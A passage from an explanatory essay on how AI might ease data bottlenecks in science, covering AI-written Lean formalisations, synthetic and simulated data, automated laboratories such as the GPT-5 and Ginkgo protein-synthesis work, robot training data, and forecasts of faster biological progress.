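*t* = ln(1 + *h*·*t*₀) / *h*

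Because of the logarithm, long waits shrink much more than short ones. The table applies this to the two invented fields that start with 1,000 examples and differ only in how steep their learning curves are.

| Field | Data grow 40% a year | AI doubles *g* once | *g* doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve | 9 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| Flat curve | 32 years | 16 years | 12 years |

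The figures in the last column are hard to achieve if the data come from experiments. By the time the flat-curve field has the 41 million examples it needs, it has to be adding about 74 million a year. If its laboratories can run only 2 million experiments a year, collecting those 41 million examples takes at least 20 years. More laboratories would raise that limit, but they wouldn't help where each experiment depends on the result of the one before. For example, ten successive rounds of a two-year experiment take 20 years, however many robots are available.

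### Formal libraries

Mathematicians have published far more than they have translated into Lean. Mathlib took about nine years to reach 2.3 million lines and still lacks large areas of mathematics.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is greater than 2. The run took about 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof is 129 pages, but it relies on much earlier work that nobody had formalised. The agents therefore had to prove about 30,000 intermediate theorems, in 13 million lines of code. Anthropic reports that the only mathematical guidance from people was an occasional instruction about what to do next.

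The first attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They built the library only after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed for the job. Prove2Me keeps a map of which theorems depend on which others, so agents can see what needs proving. It also keeps a plain-language description of each theorem, so agents can find and reuse earlier work.

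According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's formalisation because everyone already believed the theorem. He also told Anthropic that AI-written formal mathematics is now robust enough to build on. For a field that lacks a library, this second point matters more.

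Axiom Math, a start-up that trains its own models for mathematics, took on an even longer proof, the classification of the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries that can be combined and reversed, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The proof fills some 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. In October 2026, Axiom reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. It also reported that the work had exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

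Two other projects aimed to produce material that mathematicians can reuse. Axiom's agents turned the Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. According to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, this filled one of the biggest gaps in formal mathematics, in algebraic geometry. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) used thousands of agents to convert 26 open textbooks into more than 45,000 definitions and theorems. Slides for a talk of the same name list two ways that such agents fail: some keep trying the same strategy, and others give up as soon as they find that the library lacks something they need. The second problem should become rarer as the libraries grow.

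Counting lines exaggerates the progress. Claude wrote Lean about 1,700 times as fast as Mathlib's contributors had on average, but machine-written proofs are often very long-winded. The Riemann proof, for example, needed only a small fraction of its original lines. Mathlib's contributors also spend much of their time choosing definitions that will work well in many later proofs. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but not whether the definition is useful.

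Even so, a field's main formal tool grew several times larger within months, and the people who would normally do this work did very little of it. This was possible because the mathematics was already in print and agents could use Lean to check immediately whether a step was valid. It is less clear how much the new libraries will speed up discovery. Anthropic says that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results, because it can check its ideas along the way, but several of the most famous results of 2026 predate these libraries.

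### Synthetic and simulated data

Few fields have anything like Lean, but many could generate examples with a model or a simulator. Whether those examples help depends on where the new information in them comes from.

Suppose a model answers 10% of a field's questions correctly. If it trains on its own raw answers, it mostly learns its own mistakes. Now suppose that a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

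(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01)

or about 91%. With a checker that accepts 20% of the wrong answers, the share is only a third. The model supplies the guesses in both cases, and the checker supplies the information about which guesses to learn from.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, successfully used artificial data. One program drew random geometric figures, and another deduced what followed from each. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, none written by people. A language model trained on these examples helped the system solve 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. The rules of geometry already implied everything in the examples, but the model needed worked-out consequences to train on.

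When models train on synthetic data without a checker or fresh observations, errors can build up. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this happens when each model's output replaces the original data. When they added the synthetic data to the original data instead, the error stopped growing. That is much more reassuring for fields with plenty of real data than for those turning to synthetic data because they have hardly any.

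Simulators have a different weakness. If a simulator is slightly wrong about the world, a model trained on it will be wrong in the same way, no matter how many examples it sees. In a simple version of the learning curve,

error = *A*·*D*^(−*b*) + *E* + *G*

where *G* is the error caused by the gap between the simulator and reality. The steep-curve field has an irreducible error of 0.02 and needs a total error of 0.05. With a *G* of 0.02, unlimited simulation would be enough. With a *G* of 0.04, the error could never fall below 0.06, and the field would need a better simulator or real measurements.

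In 2019, OpenAI trained a program entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand. To stop the program from relying on details that the simulator got wrong, the team kept changing the friction, sizes, weights and other properties of the simulated world. The program trained for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The real hand could then solve the cube, but it succeeded on only 20% of the hardest scrambles because it often dropped the cube.

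Weather forecasting avoids much of the problem because meteorologists continually correct their simulations of past weather with observations. Cell biologists have no accurate simulator. Simulation therefore tends to help most where scientists already understand the laws and lack only the time to work out their consequences.

### Automated laboratories

Where neither a checker nor a simulator is good enough, experiments are necessary. In an automated laboratory, a program chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the program uses the results to choose the next batch.

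The largest published example that uses a general model is a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe it in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, salts, nutrients and the contents of broken-open cells. Biologists use it because they don't have to grow living cells to produce the protein, but the mixture has too many possible recipes to test by hand.

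GPT-5 designed 78 recipes for each plate of small wells, with four copies of each recipe. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours, and then measured how brightly each well glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested about 30,000 recipes, or 36,000 by the paper's broader count. The best recipe made protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

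GPT-5 deserves only part of the credit. The paper's prices imply that each litre of mixture became about 23% cheaper, and that about four-fifths of this saving came from using less cell extract and DNA. But the robots added fixed amounts of both to every standard mixture, so GPT-5 did not choose those amounts. It did find recipes that made more protein with less of both. The results also jumped in the fourth round, just after people had improved the DNA and cell extract and given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. Nobody ran a conventional optimisation program on the same robots for comparison.

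GPT-5 showed some useful knowledge of biochemistry. Before it had access to the record-holders' paper, it proposed several of the cheap ingredients important to their recipe. Only two of its 480 plates had serious design errors. But people still wrote the robots' instructions, prepared the ingredients and solved practical problems. In the first round, for instance, copies of the same recipe gave such different results that staff had to change some of the stock solutions.

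OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the gain applies to one protein in one system. The team tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins and made six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard test. A cheaper recipe would still help biologists generate other data, so this is a small example of AI improving a tool they need.

A smaller system at Kobe University had more trouble. In *Development of the autonomous lab system to support biotechnology research*, Fushimi, Nakai and colleagues (2025) used robots and a statistical search program to adjust four nutrients fed to a strain of *E. coli*. They wanted the bacteria to grow faster and to produce more glutamic acid, which the food industry uses as a flavouring.

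The program's best recipe for growth seemed to improve on the standard one by 94.7%. When the team repeated the experiment, the improvement after the same length of time was only 2.9%, although by 48 hours it was 32%. Fushimi and colleagues think they measured growth when it was changing so fast that a small difference in timing greatly affected the result. Picking the best of many noisy results also favours those that were high by chance.

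For glutamic acid, the program found an improvement of only 3.5%. Cells regulate glutamic acid tightly to protect themselves from acidity and from changes in osmotic pressure, and the program was adjusting only nutrients. The researchers suggest giving it measurements of acidity and pressure as well. That may help, but the program had also tried only 24 combinations of the four nutrients, and a plain search of 256 found one that yielded 18% more glutamic acid.

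Automation does not make cells grow faster either. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a robot chemist that ran nearly 700 experiments in eight days to find a better catalyst. A similar robot growing eye cells from stem cells tested 143 conditions in 111 days. The chemistry robot worked almost 70 times as fast, mainly because the cells needed time to develop. The stem-cell robot's cultures still scored 88% better than the best earlier ones grown by hand.

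The Ginkgo laboratory compensated for slow reactions by running thousands of them at once. Each reaction took less than a day, but the laboratory completed only one round a month, so better organisation could probably have sped it up considerably. A biologist studying ageing in mice has much less scope to speed up the work, because most of the time is spent waiting for the mice to age.

### Data for robots

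Robotics has lacked data because, although people have put trillions of words online, hardly anyone records exact physical movements, such as those of a hand folding a shirt. Developers usually collect these recordings by having people steer robots through a task, which produces at most one hour of data per hour of work.

One remedy is to pool recordings from different robots. In the Open X-Embodiment project of 2023, laboratories combined more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data, a small model trained on the whole collection succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' own methods. In laboratories with plenty of data, the small model did not beat one trained only on the local recordings, but a much larger model did. This resembles OpenAI's results on transfer from text to Python.

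More recent systems transfer particular skills from one robot body to another. Google DeepMind reported in September 2025 that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could control a humanoid robot in tasks it had learned only from recordings of a pair of table-mounted arms, and could control the arms in tasks learned only from recordings of the humanoid. The company Physical Intelligence trained its model π0.5 to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only 2.4% of the examples in its first stage of training came from mobile robots doing household work. The rest came from other robots, the web and other sources.

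Ordinary video of people could provide far more data than robots can. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence found that adding video of people roughly doubled a robot's performance in situations that only the human video covered. The video helped only when the model had already trained on a wide variety of robots. With less varied training, the model apparently could not relate a human hand to a robot's gripper. If the pattern continues, robot data will make human video more useful, and the data shortage could ease quite suddenly.

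Companies are also simply collecting more data. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of real manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Its models improved predictably with more data, though the smallest ones stopped benefiting. All these results come from the developers, and most of the tests involve picking up, moving or folding things. The results are good evidence that one robot's data can help another, but people still produce most of the data, and AI makes each hour of it more useful.

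### Records and questions that AI cannot supply

Some data exist, but the law keeps researchers from using them, and a better model would not change that. A hospital may hold the records that a medical model needs but have no right to share them. The European Union's health data law came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on using records for research apply only from March 2029.

Artificial patient records are a popular alternative to real ones, but they don't fully solve the privacy problem. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso tested several ways of generating artificial records and found that the results either revealed too much about real people or lost much of what made the originals useful. It was hard to predict which would happen. Unusual patients are at most risk, and they are often the ones researchers most need to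 learn about.

Other fields lack an agreed test. AI can write a marking scheme for a history essay or a policy report in seconds, but people who disagree about what makes good work will also disagree about the scheme. Even where a test is possible, a scheme written by AI may not predict its results. In the Ginkgo experiment, a language model acting as a senior scientist scored many of GPT-5's designs in advance, and the best recipes came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike. The laboratory found this out by measuring the protein. Researchers in a field with no such measurement might have gone on trusting the scores.

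### Could AI compress a century of biology?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He accepts that the pace of biological processes in cells and animals, poor data, and regulation all slow research. But he thinks much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR and better microscopes, which let scientists measure or change things they couldn't before. Many of these could have come years earlier if more talented people had been looking for them. Millions of AI researchers might therefore make such discoveries ten times as often, and each new tool would speed up later work.

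His argument thus depends on AI being able to remove the bottlenecks as well as work around them. By the speed-up formula 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*), a tenfold gain requires AI to speed up at least 90% of the work, even if it makes that share infinitely fast. Vas Narasimhan forecasts that drug development time will fall from 12 years to eight, a gain of only 1.5 times. But the two forecasts measure different things. If AI helped companies start ten times as many good projects, patients would eventually get ten times as many new medicines a year, even if each one still took eight years to develop.

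Sceptics reply that most of the extra projects would not be good ones. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley made the underlying argument in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). Drug companies choose compounds by testing them in cells, animals and other stand-ins for patients. Scannell and Bosley calculated that raising the correlation between such a test and the result in patients by 0.1 could be worth more than testing ten or a hundred times as many compounds. If the tests predict poorly how compounds will work in patients, AI and robots will mostly produce more candidates that fail in people.

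That reply assumes that AI will speed up the existing tests without making them much more accurate. The automated laboratories built so far fit this assumption, because people chose what the laboratories would measure. If AI can help biologists invent better measurements, the same calculation supports Amodei, because even a small improvement in accuracy would be worth more than an enormous number of extra experiments.
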